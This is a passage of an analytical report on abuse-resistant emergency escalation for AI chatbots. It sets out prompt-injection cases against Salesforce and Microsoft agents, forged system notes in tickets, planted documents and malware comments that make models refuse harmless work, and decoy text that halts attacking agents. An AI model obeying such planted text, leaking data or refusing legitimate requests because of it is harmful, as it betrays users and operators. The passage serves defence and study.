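Allison Nixon, chief research officer at the security firm Unit 221B, told Bloomberg that company safety teams had quietly saved lives many times because the law let them respond quickly. She said that in each case where a company had been fooled, someone had been "trying to do the right thing". Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* includes a June 2022 emergency request from Colombian police about a potential terrorist attack in a sample of cases where Meta produced some data. Meta chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often such disclosures help. Still, if an attack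 is hours away and the data could identify the attacker, people could die while the company waits for a court order.

For police requests, then, "never" is too strict. That rule is easier to defend for anonymous chatbot users, who are harder to identify or punish and often don't need the access themselves. If a user says his sister may have taken an overdose, the agent could alert a human, who could give her address to an ambulance service. She would then get help if she needs it, without the user learning where she lives. A false report could send an ambulance for nothing, but that is much less harmful than helping a violent man find her.

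This works only if somebody acts on the alert in time. If the alert sat in a queue for an hour, the sister could die even though the company had protected her address. If no ambulance could reach her but the user was next door, refusing to give the address could be fatal. A claim that was 50% likely to be true would then exceed the 33% threshold in the table, so the agent should disclose the address.

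Such cases are probably rare, and any violent former partner could exploit a general exception for them by inventing the same story. An operator might reasonably accept a small risk of a wrongful refusal to avoid a much larger number of dangerous disclosures. The case for direct access is stronger when the request comes from a paramedic whose identity the service has already confirmed, because they can use the address immediately and would risk their job by lying.

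## Can an outsider plant a trigger in a form field, ticket or log?

An outsider who can write part of a support ticket may be able to plant a trigger there. A customer, an employee and a computer program may each have written part of the ticket, so a model reading it usually has less evidence of who is making an emergency claim than a service that has confirmed a paramedic's identity.

Researchers have used planted text to make AI systems leak customer records and refuse harmless requests, and at least one malware author has tried the same technique against security tools. None of these cases shows an outsider's text making a system escalate to a human reviewer, though some products could send a blocked request to a human for review.

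### One support ticket, from web form to model

A support ticket is made up of structured fields, which are labelled slots that software can pass to a model. For example, a customer of an internet provider might fill in a web form with an order number and a description of the problem. The provider's software checks the format, saves the answers in a database and adds its own fields, such as a priority and a system note about the customer's contract.

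| Field | Who should fill it in | Format check | What a valid value leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Customer | Nine digits | Whether the order is theirs |
| Priority | Staff or software | Low, normal, high or urgent | Who chose it |
| System note | Software | Under 500 characters | Whether software wrote it |
| Description | Customer | Under 5,000 characters | Almost everything |

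The database stores a ticket's priority and description in separate fields, so the provider can allow only staff to change the priority, whatever a customer types in the description. That protection ends when a program joins the labels and values into one piece of text for the model. The priority label is then ordinary text, like the description. If the description includes a line that looks like a priority label or a system note, the model may see two of them and have to work out which one counts.

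Careful formatting offers only partial protection. JSON, a common format for structured data, puts quotation marks around each piece of text, and an ordinary program treats everything inside them as content, so a customer can't create a new field by typing something that looks like one. A language model receives the labels, the quotation marks and the customer's words as a single sequence, and any of them can affect what it writes next. It will usually interpret the quotation marks correctly, but no fixed rule guarantees that it will.

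Even a genuine priority field doesn't show who chose its value. "Urgent" is a valid entry whether it came from a nurse, an impatient customer or a faulty program. Hackers exploited a similar gap when they sent forged police requests to Apple and Meta.

### Data and commands in the same channel

In his 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on his blog, Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier described an older version of this problem. In the 1960s, AT&T's pay phones sent callers' voices and the network's commands along the same path. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce it. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could imitate the new ones too. The weakness lasted until a new system, standard by the 1980s, sent commands on a separate channel where whistling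 had no effect.

Schneier argued that prompt injection has the same cause, because the model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one kind of input. Developers can block each trick they know about, but the possible variations are endless. He thought a fix like the telephone companies' was not yet available, since language models are useful partly because data changes what they do. He left open that a researcher might one day find a way to separate instructions from data.

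Escalation rules make it even harder to separate data from instructions. If a customer writes that smoke is coming out of the router, that sentence is data, but the provider also wants the system to act on it. A system that never acted on customers' words would be safe from planted triggers, but it couldn't escalate a real emergency that a customer reported.

### Obeying a field and counting a word in it

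Planted text can set off an escalation rule if a model follows an instruction in it or a detector reacts to a word in it. In the internet provider's case, the description might tell the model to mark the ticket as urgent, and the model might do so. A keyword rule that scans the whole ticket fires on a crisis term in the description, an attached file or a quoted email, even if the model ignores every instruction in them. A classifier that scores the text can fail in the same way.

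Training a model to ignore instructions in tickets doesn't stop a separate detector from counting words. An outsider can trigger that detector just by getting a suitable word into something it reads, without knowing how to manipulate a language model.

The more text a detector reads, the more often it will fire by accident as well. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, reads 20 documents with each conversation, and flags the conversation if any one of them matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

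1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

With 100 emergencies in a million conversations and a 95% detection rate, precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real emergencies) would fall from 8.7% to about 0.5%. An operator could avoid much of this drop by scanning only what the user typed, but would then miss a threat in an attached letter.

### How a few planted words can block harmless requests

Most experiments on deliberately caused false positives have looked at safeguards that block text. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025, first released in 2024) tested whether a short planted text could make a safeguard block someone else's harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. They used a program to search for short text that was not obviously dangerous but caused as many blocks as possible.

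| Safeguard or model | Could the attacker inspect its parameters? | Harmless requests blocked, text at the end | Harmless requests blocked, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 15.5% |
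| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Meta publishes Llama Guard's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can inspect them. For a support ticket, the last column is probably the better guide, since someone who fills in one field doesn't control what the software puts after it. By that measure, each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the one before. Zhang and colleagues concluded that its developers had paid too little attention to false positives.

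A list of banned words would not have solved the problem. When the researchers barred toxic words from the planted text, inserting it at a random position still caused Llama Guard 3 to block 82% of requests. Short requests were the most vulnerable, which is a concern for support tickets of one or two sentences.

GPT-4o did much better. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that its reasoning made it harder to fool is doubtful, because GPT-4o doesn't work through a problem before answering as later reasoning models do. Text that the program had tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% of those to GPT-4o. An operator with an unusual or private safeguard may therefore be safer than one using a popular public model, at least from attackers who can't send test messages to the safeguard.

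The experiment assumed that the attacker could change the template a victim's software adds to every request, for instance through phishing or a software flaw. That is more access than a web form gives, and that one change can block nearly everything the victim sends. A planted ticket causes trouble only when a system reads it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting the model's training data. They used as few as 20 training examples, some of which showed the model refusing a harmless request that contained an innocuous trigger sentence. GPT-3.5 then refused 78% of harmless requests that contained the sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. A customer could rarely do this, because they would need to control the answers in the training data as well as the questions.

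The two defences tested against planted text both reduced the number of wrongly blocked requests, but the safeguards then caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary ones. An emergency detector with the same detection rate would miss more than seven in ten emergencies.

### Documents that make a model refuse harmless questions

Many support bots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the user's question. If outsiders can add to the collection, they can plant text that the model will read in other people's conversations.

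In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each of 600 harmless questions from three public datasets. Each document described an invented risk that made answering the question seem harmful or unlawful, and none contained instructions. The nine models tested, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, left between 46% and 94.5% of the questions unanswered, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures exclude questions that a model couldn't answer even without the attack.

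The paper compared this method with older ones that do rely on instructions. The table gives results for one dataset, HotpotQA, where the search software always delivered these planted documents to GPT-5.2.

| What the planted document contained | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, after a filter screened new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to take up a forbidden subject | 68.4% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
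| A relevant safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 94.7% | 87.7% | 0.0% |
| A relevant account of a risk, with no instruction | 61.3% | 94.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always ignored the crude instruction but usually followed one placed inside a plausible safety warning. Meta's Prompt-Guard filter detected those warnings as prompt injection and blocked them. It was much less effective against documents without instructions, which look like ordinary reference material. These documents also misled GPT-5.2 more easily than the older, smaller Llama-3-8B, perhaps because GPT-5.2 was more sensitive to the risks they described.

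The model in this experiment had to connect the described risk with the question, which takes more than counting alarming words. It was not following anyone's instructions. Different developers restrict many of the same subjects, so a document written to stop one model from answering often stops others. On another of the datasets, documents tuned only on Llama-3-8B blocked 83% of questions to GPT-5.2.

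An attacker needs a collection that accepts outside material and has to guess what people will ask. Guessing is easy at a help desk, where hundreds of customers ask how to reset a password. The measured rates may overstate how often the models refused for safety reasons, because Li and colleagues counted a model as refusing when it said it was unable to answer.

### Customer forms at Salesforce and Microsoft

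Security researchers have shown that business products followed instructions entered in public forms. One such flaw, named ForcedLeak by the research team Noma Labs, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. A form for potential customers had a description field that accepted about 42,000 characters, and an outsider could hide commands there.

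When Agentforce later processed the entry, it carried out the hidden commands along with the legitimate ones. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the agent could look up sensitive information about sales leads and send it to a web domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted where its agents could send output. These fixes were in place by 8 September 2025, and the flaw became public on 25 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

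Those fixes closed the route used to send the data out. They wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from following other instructions in a form entry, such as one to mark a ticket urgent, because that sends nothing to an outside address.

A few months later, Capsule Security found similar flaws in both companies' products. According to TechTarget, attackers could extract data by putting instructions in public Salesforce forms. They could do the same with forms in Microsoft's SharePoint, which passed their contents to an agent built with Copilot Studio. In the Microsoft case, an attacker could fake a system message in a public comment field, much like the forged system note in the internet provider's ticket. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record of the Microsoft flaw, states that the attacker didn't need to log in and classes the flaw as command injection, a category that existed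 long before language models.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) notes that both companies issued patches. Salesforce also emphasised having a person confirm its agents' actions. That can stop a leak, but only if the person checks more carefully than most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Outsiders can also use the confirmation step to create work for employees, because each planted instruction the agent tries to follow may produce another approval request.

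### Text planted in malware, web pages and decoy passwords

Outsiders can also put text into security logs. A log of failed logins may record whatever username a stranger typed, and a website's log records the web addresses visitors requested. If a model reads these logs, an outsider can put words in front of it without ever getting into the system.

Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malware developer who tried something similar with a file. The spyware began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text didn't affect how the spyware ran. It targeted security tools that send the start of a file to a language model, which might refuse to continue or become confused before it reached the malicious code.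 Older methods that look for known patterns or watch what a program does still worked. The account doesn't show that the trick fooled any particular company's scanner.

A refusal triggered by planted text can be hard to diagnose. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on an AI agent's own blog, describes text on the agent's Wikipedia talk page that ended its session every time it fetched the page. The agent got no error message, and finding the cause took 12 hours. Nobody seems to have confirmed the story independently, but it illustrates a real weakness in unattended agents. If an agent monitoring a crisis inbox stops without warning, it could miss every later message.

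Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers. In *Context Bombs* (2026), the security company Tracebit placed short texts that trigger safeguards inside a decoy password in a simulated company's cloud account. It then told agents running on five leading models to break into the account as testers and do as much as they could. Agents that read the decoy often stopped because the model or its provider blocked further work.

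| What the AI attacker achieved | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| At least one of ten attack routes | 91% | 15% |

These effects are large, although Tracebit sells such decoys and has an interest in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of ordinary runs and in none of the runs with planted text. But the 152 runs were spread over five models and two conditions, so each combination had only about 15 runs, and 15 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. Tracebit didn't test models whose owners had removed the safeguards, and attackers may also learn to filter out the text.

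The text could stop the defender's own agents too. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the defender doesn't use, and placing it where an agent doing ordinary work is unlikely to look. An agent whose job is to check every stored password would still find it.

### From a blocked request to a human review

Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Tracebit all measured whether a model or safeguard stopped, and the Salesforce and Microsoft cases involved stolen data. The Tracebit study also included alerts to people, since its decoy notifies the defender whenever anyone reads it. That alert doesn't depend on what the decoy contains, so an outsider couldn't cause it by typing the same words into a form.

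These results matter for escalation because many systems must handle requests that the model refuses. If a help desk passes refused questions to staff, a planted document that causes refusals also creates more cases for staff to review. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a day, 500 of them about resetting passwords, and a planted document makes the bot refuse 76% of those 500. Staff would receive 380 extra cases, or more than six hours of work at a minute each. The attacker would need to write only one document, whereas someone flooding reviewers through a chat window has to keep sending messages.

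If a security team sends a human every file its model refuses to analyse, it will spend time on nuisance files. But dropping those files without telling anyone may let spyware through, which may suit a malware author very well. Under the threshold rule for escalation, human review is the better choice if missing malware would do far more harm than losing an analyst's time.

Planted text could probably also set off an emergency detector, which works much like a safeguard, but the success rates could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues' program tuned its text to make particular safeguards block requests, and an emergency detector detects other things.

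### How well do the technical defences work?

Developers can train a model to rank instructions, so that the company's rules outrank a customer's request and text in a document has no authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out such a ranking. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models have become better at following one, since the crude instruction worked about 15 times as often on Llama-3-8B as on GPT-5.2. This evidence is indirect, because the two models differ in many other ways. The training also did little to stop GPT-5.2 from following the instruction inside a relevant safety warning, which it did 88% of the time.

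The software around the model can undo this training by giving text the wrong priority. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* summarises a study of 12 versions of the software that runs AI agents. As that software assembled the model's input, it could place text from code repositories, tools or add-ons among the higher-priority instructions. Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would then follow instructions an outsider had planted in that text.

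Filters that look for prompt injection are easier to add but also easier to get around. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance reported that an agent built with Copilot Studio leaked data without anyone clicking anything, and Microsoft fixed the problem within two months. The researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter, and they doubted that it made such agents safe. Results for the Prompt-Guard filter support that doubt. Prompt-Guard stopped every planted safety warning sent to GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA but let through most of the documents that gave no instruction.

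Li and colleagues tried other defences against their documents, with mixed results. The figures are for GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Checking whether the refusal was justified | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Rejecting documents that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

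Checking the refusal barely helped, because the planted document supplied a believable reason for it. A human reviewer who saw only the question and that document might be misled in the same way. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the model's internal representations to reduce needless refusals when harmful documents accompany a harmless question. A developer who used this approach would need to check that the model still refused harmful questions.

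Separate channels are the strongest defence where they are possible. The internet provider's escalation software could read the priority directly from the database, where only staff can change it, rather than from the model's output, so nothing in the description could forge it. Salesforce's restriction on web addresses works similarly, since ordinary software enforces it whatever the model has read. But a model or a detector still has to read the description, because the provider can't list in advance every way of saying that a router is on fire.

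Provenance labels, which record who wrote each piece of text, could help with that remaining part. Software has to attach the label and store it where outsiders can't write, or a customer could forge it as easily as they could forge a system note. A detector could then distinguish a suicidal sentence that a user typed from the same sentence in a news article the user attached. An operator could also stop one person's text from changing what the model may do for another.

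A label showing that a customer wrote a message can't establish whether an emergency is real, because the customer may be lying. OpenAI's specification treats text from outside sources as information without authority, which is sensible when an email contains an instruction for an agent to forward someone's messages. A customer's description has no authority either, but it may be the only place where they can tell the company that they are in danger, so an escalation rule has to take it seriously.

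## Do fines or checks before dispatch reduce false alarms?

A company that takes every emergency message seriously must pay someone to read each one, while the sender usually pays nothing. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality, and it tends to make people use a service too often or too carelessly. Burglar alarms create the same problem for the police, and several cities have recorded the results of trying to solve it.

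Fines reduced false burglar alarms in some cities but had little lasting effect in others. Having a guard check each alarm first cut police responses by about 90% in some of the cities that tried it. Neither result applies easily to chatbots, because most false burglar alarms come from carelessness and every alarm has a fixed address.

### How one false alarm delays the cases behind it

In *The Disturbance Model and Congestion in Emergency Response*, Blackstone, Buck and colleagues compare police time to a village common, which anyone may use and which gets worse for everyone when too many people do. Officers who drive to a false alarm can't answer another call, and they only learn it was false after they arrive.

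Reviewers' time works the same way. Suppose one reviewer spends ten minutes on each case and a new case arrives every 12 minutes, so nobody has to wait. If somebody sends a false alarm just before the next case arrives, that case waits ten minutes. The reviewer catches up by only two minutes per case, so the four after it wait eight, six, four and two minutes. The false alarm makes five other people wait a total of 30 minutes.

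If k false alarms arrive together, the first case behind them waits 10k minutes and each later one waits two minutes less. That delays 5k cases by an average of 5k + 1 minutes, so the total waiting time is

5k(5k + 1) = 25k² + 5k minutes

| False alarms sent together | Reviewer's time | Other cases delayed | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 15 | 4 hours |
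| 6 | 1 hour | 30 | 15.5 hours |

Six false alarms cause 31 times as much waiting as one, and the queue takes six hours to recover. A busier reviewer has less spare time to catch up. If cases arrived every 11 minutes, a single false alarm would delay ten cases and cause 55 minutes of waiting in total. A charge that covered only the reviewer's ten minutes would leave out much of the harm.

### Who pays for false burglar alarms?

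Between 94% and 99% of the burglar alarms police respond to are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2011), a US police guide, estimates that American police responded to 36 million alarms in 2002 at a cost of $1.8 billion. Each false alarm typically takes two officers about 20 minutes. Most are accidents, such as an employee forgetting the code or a pet setting off a motion detector.

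Salt Lake City shows how little of this cost owners may pay. Until December 2000, the city allowed each owner four free false alarms a year and charged $100 for each additional one. Each response cost the police about $60, so an owner with four false alarms cost the city $240 and paid nothing. The fines didn't cover the cost until an owner's tenth false alarm of the year. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) reports that only 12% of homes and businesses had alarms, so most taxpayers were paying for a service they didn't use. Owners didn't get much from the service either, since police took an average of 40 minutes to arrive.

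### Permits and fines

Salt Lake City introduced those fines in 1994. False alarms fell by 16% in the first year and rose by 13% in the next, which left them about 5% below their original level. Sampson says permits and rising fines have limited effect, partly because the early reductions tend to fade and some cities collect as little as 60% of what owners owe.

Results were much better in Montgomery County, Maryland. Police there responded to almost one false alarm per alarm system in 1995, but only about one for every five systems in 2012. The county combined fines with compulsory registration and stricter checks by alarm companies, so the drop can't be attributed to fines alone. A study summarised by the Office of Justice Programs (2012) found that similar measures cut false alarms by about 60% in both the county and Seattle.

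The alarm industry prefers this approach and commissioned a study of it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Model Alarm Ordinance* (Kuhns, 2022) found that the share of alarm owners in Charlotte, North Carolina, with no false alarms in a year rose from 92.9% in 2011 to 96.6% in 2020. But Kuhns had no data from before the rules began, and the industry body helped choose the places he studied. The results may partly reflect which cities already managed alarms well.

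Fines also don't affect everyone equally. In the congestion model by Blackstone, Buck and colleagues, well-behaved owners should pay more per false alarm than badly behaved ones, because fines improve their behaviour more. This is a problem for any operator that hopes to deter abuse, because the people who respond most to a penalty may be those who were already trying to be careful.

### Sending a guard before the police

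In December 2000, Salt Lake City changed to verified response, under which police come to a burglar alarm only after someone confirms signs of a break-in. Alarm companies usually send a private guard, who looks for an open door or a broken window and calls the police if they find either. The police then treat the call as a top priority.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Valid alarms | Burglaries in the city |
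|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 | 2,831 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 2,512 |
| 2006 | 473 | 7 | 2,244 |

Police responses fell by 90% in a year and stayed low. Valid alarms also fell, but police may have recorded break-ins confirmed by a guard as burglary calls instead, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that they missed burglaries. Guards typically arrived within six to 15 minutes. Police also reached other urgent calls sooner, though published estimates of the improvement range from under one minute to more than six.

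Much of the work moved to the guards, who still had to visit each building. The owner now paid for the visit, typically $35 or less. The city also introduced fines starting with the first false alarm that police attended, so the guards may not account for the whole reduction.

In the figures that Blackstone and colleagues collected from other cities, false alarms reported to police fell by 97% over two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado. A check before dispatch achieves little if police often come without it, and an official in Broomfield told the researchers that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms at their discretion.

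### Did burglars take advantage?

Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan found that Salt Lake City had about 560 fewer burglaries a year than it would have had if police had kept responding to unconfirmed alarms, a reduction equal to 26% of the city's burglaries in 2000. The alarm industry had warned that burglaries would rise under such a policy. The study used data from other cities to estimate what would have happened without it.

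Most of the estimated 26% reduction in burglaries depends on the model's prediction that they would otherwise have risen. Recorded burglaries averaged about 2,070 a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4% fewer than in 2000. The comparison used only ten cities, including Salt Lake City, and the researchers say they "do not claim causation". Their data are better evidence against a large, lasting rise in burglary than for a large fall.

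The industry had other objections. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a column by an alarm company employee, argued that after five years Salt Lake City had no less crime and its police were no less overworked. An industry representative in Detroit said that no company had enough staff to check every alarm, according to Police Magazine. Alarm companies also stood to lose sales. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% from the five years before the change to the five years after. If alarms deter burglars, that drop also harms the public.

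Dallas tried verified response for businesses in 2006, and false alarms reported to police fell by 45% in a year. Security Sales & Integration's *Business Burglaries Up in Dallas Since Verified Response* reported 18% more business burglaries in the first month than a year earlier, although many businesses weren't yet under the policy. An industry group later put the rise for 2006 at 3%. But according to Governing, the police chief said business burglaries had dropped slightly since the policy began. The council repealed the policy in September 2007 by 11 votes to 4, against the chief's advice.

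In October 2024, Seattle police stopped responding to alarms when the only evidence was a sensor signal. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* says that less than 4% of about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 led to an arrest or a crime report. Margulies (2025), in *Seattle's Lesson on Verified Response*, complained that the city had given companies less than a month's notice and argued for strict fines on the few sites that cause most false alarms. An industry campaign, *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, asked owners whether they wanted to "risk being part of the 4%".

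Four percent of 13,000 alarm calls is still 520 calls connected to a crime, but police couldn't necessarily have stopped those crimes. Salt Lake City police caught only five burglars through alarm calls in 1999. Overall crime in Seattle fell by 18% in 2025, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026), but that figure covers far more than burglary and can't show the effect of the alarm policy.

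### Charging people for false emergencies

A typed emergency message is more like a panic button than a burglar alarm, because a person sends it on purpose. Cities with verified response generally still send police to panic alarms without a check. Sampson considers confirming panic alarms first unrealistic and recommends charging for false ones instead. Seattle bills alarm companies $230 for a false panic alarm, twice the charge for a false burglar alarm, according to the city's *Alarm System Monitoring*.

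Fines may help, but they haven't made panic alarms reliable. Salt Lake City's remaining alarm responses, mostly to panic, robbery and duress alarms, fell from 898 in 2001 to 350 in 2016 as fines rose. Yet Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* says 99% of such alarms are still false. The studies don't report whether the fines made anyone in real danger hesitate to use an alarm.

A chatbot operator would have more trouble collecting a fine, because a user can abandon a free account more easily than an alarm owner can abandon a building to avoid a $100 bill. The user would lose at most the money and effort needed to replace the account. Suppose that these are worth $2, that reviewers recognise 90% of false emergencies, and that they mistake 20% of real ones for false ones.

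| Who raises the alarm | Expected loss with a $100 fine | Expected loss with a $1,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| A careless user who keeps the account and pays | $90 | $900 |
| A malicious user who abandons the account | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| A person in a real emergency who pays | $20 | $200 |

Raising the fine makes asking for help ten times as expensive for the person in danger without affecting the malicious user. A suicidal person may already doubt that their situation is serious enough to bother anyone with, and even a small charge could confirm that doubt. The error rate may also be higher than 20%, since the clinicians in Rissmiller and Wayslow's study were no better than chance at recognising truthful patients.

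Charging businesses makes more sense. Seattle bills the alarm company, which is easier to find than its customers and can improve its equipment. The supplier of a customer-service bot could similarly charge a shop whose badly written rule keeps escalating ordinary complaints, since the shop has a contract and can rewrite the rule. But if the shop paid for every false alarm and nothing for a miss, it would have a reason to write a rule that escalates too rarely, so charging the shop is safer for refund requests than for suicide threats.

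### Suspending accounts and limiting repeat triggers

Some cities stop responding to owners who raise too many false alarms or don't pay their fines. Under Salt Lake City's old rules, suspended owners usually hadn't arranged for anyone else to come, so nobody answered their next alarm. An AI company that suspended a user for false emergencies would create the same danger. The suspension would also do little to stop an abuser who can open another account.

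Los Angeles chose a milder penalty in 2004. After an owner had two false alarms within 12 months, police responded to that owner's alarms only if somebody had verified them. The city also raised its fines, and alarm calls fell by about half in 2005. An AI company could likewise require more evidence before sending the police a case involving a user with repeated false alarms, while its own reviewers kept reading that user's messages.

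A limit on repeat triggers would work best if a few accounts caused most of the false alarms. Blackstone, Hakim and Spiegel (2002) report that 20% of alarm users cause 80% of false alarms. If 100 chatbot users raised 1,000 false alarms in that pattern, the worst 20 would average 40 each, and limiting each to five would remove 700. But Salt Lake City police blamed most of their false alarms on new owners who didn't yet know how to use the equipment, and a limit on repeats would do little to prevent a new user's first mistakes.

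Disposable accounts also get around the limit. Someone who wants to send 100 false alarms under a limit of five per account needs 20 accounts, which would cost $40 at $2 each. A person in crisis may have only one account and could become more desperate after reaching the limit, so software that discards any further messages might discard the most important one.

### Asking for confirmation

Many cities require alarm companies to phone the owner before calling the police. Sampson reports that trying a second number as well cuts calls to police by around 25% to 40%. A chatbot could do something similar by asking whether the user is in danger now. The bored employee who typed "this meeting is killing me" would say no, and a reviewer would not need to see the message.

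Someone lying about an emergency would say yes when asked to confirm it. Answering would take them a few seconds, and the reviewer would still spend ten minutes on the case. Some people in real danger wouldn't answer, because they had lost consciousness or a violent partner had come into the room. If the software treated silence as a no, it would dismiss some of the most urgent cases.

Verified response works against false burglar alarms because a guard looks at the building instead of asking the alarm's owner. An AI company rarely has anyone who can visit a user, so the closest equivalent is a reviewer who reads the conversation before anyone calls the police. This can save police time and spare people needless visits, but false alarms still take up the reviewers' time because they have to read the conversations.

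## How can escalation resist abuse and stay open to real emergencies?

A liar and a person in danger can type the same words, so no design will stop every false alarm and let every real one through. But an operator can limit what a false alarm achieves, how many other people it delays and how long its effects last. Each of the five design rules below does some of this but also risks missing or delaying some real emergencies.

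### Let a trigger start a review but not decide the outcome

The most basic rule is that a trigger can send a case to a reviewer but can't call the police, close an account or release data on its own. Someone who types a false emergency then gets a minute of the reviewer's attention and usually little else. Psychiatric emergency departments already work this way. They assess patients who say they are suicidal but don't necessarily admit them.

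The drawback is delay, so software should still act at once when a mistake would do almost no harm. Under the threshold rule, such a response is worth giving even when an emergency is very unlikely. For example, a crisis-line number does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, and OpenAI has ChatGPT show local crisis services in the conversation.

Someone who is losing consciousness or hiding from a violent adult can't use a phone number, so they depend on the reviewer. If no reviewer answers, passing the case to another team is a sensible default. Calling the police automatically when time runs out would be dangerous, because a flood of other alarms could keep reviewers busy until a report about an innocent person went to the police unchecked.

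### Group similar flags and share out the queue

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, one person who sends 300 false alarms can delay everyone who comes after them. Reviewers could instead take one case from each account in turn, which caps each account's share of the queue. The table shows how long a person with a real emergency would wait if they arrived just after the 300 false alarms and a single reviewer spent a minute on each case.

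| Accounts used to send the 300 false alarms | Wait in order of arrival | Wait if accounts take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 1 minute |
| 30 | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Taking turns therefore works very well against one account but does not work against 300 accounts, which would cost $600 at $2 each. It is still worth doing because a few sources often cause much of the load, as one patient did in the San Francisco intensive care units.

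A person in crisis who writes ten times should not have to wait ten turns, so the software should combine their messages into one case. People who share an account could still wait longer than others. For example, if a school's pupils all used one login, two pupils in danger would have to wait for separate turns. An operator could give such organisations a larger share of turns after confirming who they are.

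Grouping messages with similar wording can save a lot of time, but it is risky if reviewers dismiss a whole group after reading a few. In the earlier example, five of the 260 identical pleas were real. A reviewer who read 20 at random would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of the five. Many similar messages could also come from people trapped in the same building. It is safer to show the messages side by side, with each account's history, and have the reviewer decide on each one.

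Both methods require the operator to keep records that link people to their crises. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of even inferred information about someone's mental health. An operator could reduce this problem by deleting the links after a few days, but it would then be harder to recognise someone who raised a false alarm every month.

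### Keep some reviewers in reserve and test their attention

In the earlier example, a flood of 1,000 false emergencies made the next real case wait 50 minutes for a team of 20 reviewers. If four of those reviewers handle only accounts more than a month old, a flood from new accounts won't delay people with older ones, but the other 16 reviewers will need about 63 minutes to clear it.

The reserved reviewers also tire less. Turan's load-aware policy protects reviewers by escalating fewer cases, whereas a reserve can protect some of them without raising the threshold for anyone. The drawback is that people in crisis who have just opened an account wait about 13 minutes longer. Attackers may also have old or stolen accounts. But account age is a better basis for a reserve than the detector's risk score, because a person faking an emergency will usually write something that scores highly.

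Managers can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding cases with known answers to the queue. Ditz and colleagues recommend similar exercises for oversight staff, such as simulated phishing campaigns, to help them recognise manipulation. There is little evidence that test cases would keep reviewers of AI conversations alert, so they are mainly useful for measuring attention.

Measuring how often reviewers miss emergencies takes many test cases. If they miss 30%, a test with 50 cases could give a figure anywhere from 17% to 43%. With 500 cases the range narrows to between 26% and 34%, but reviewing them takes more than eight hours at a minute each. During a flood of escalations, that time could delay the response to a real emergency. However, an operator that removes the test cases whenever the queue grows won't learn how its reviewers perform under pressure.

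Reviewers might also suspect that a real emergency is a test. Managers should tell them to treat every case as real, and the software should intercept test cases after the reviewer decides but before anyone contacts the police.

### Require more than text before widening access

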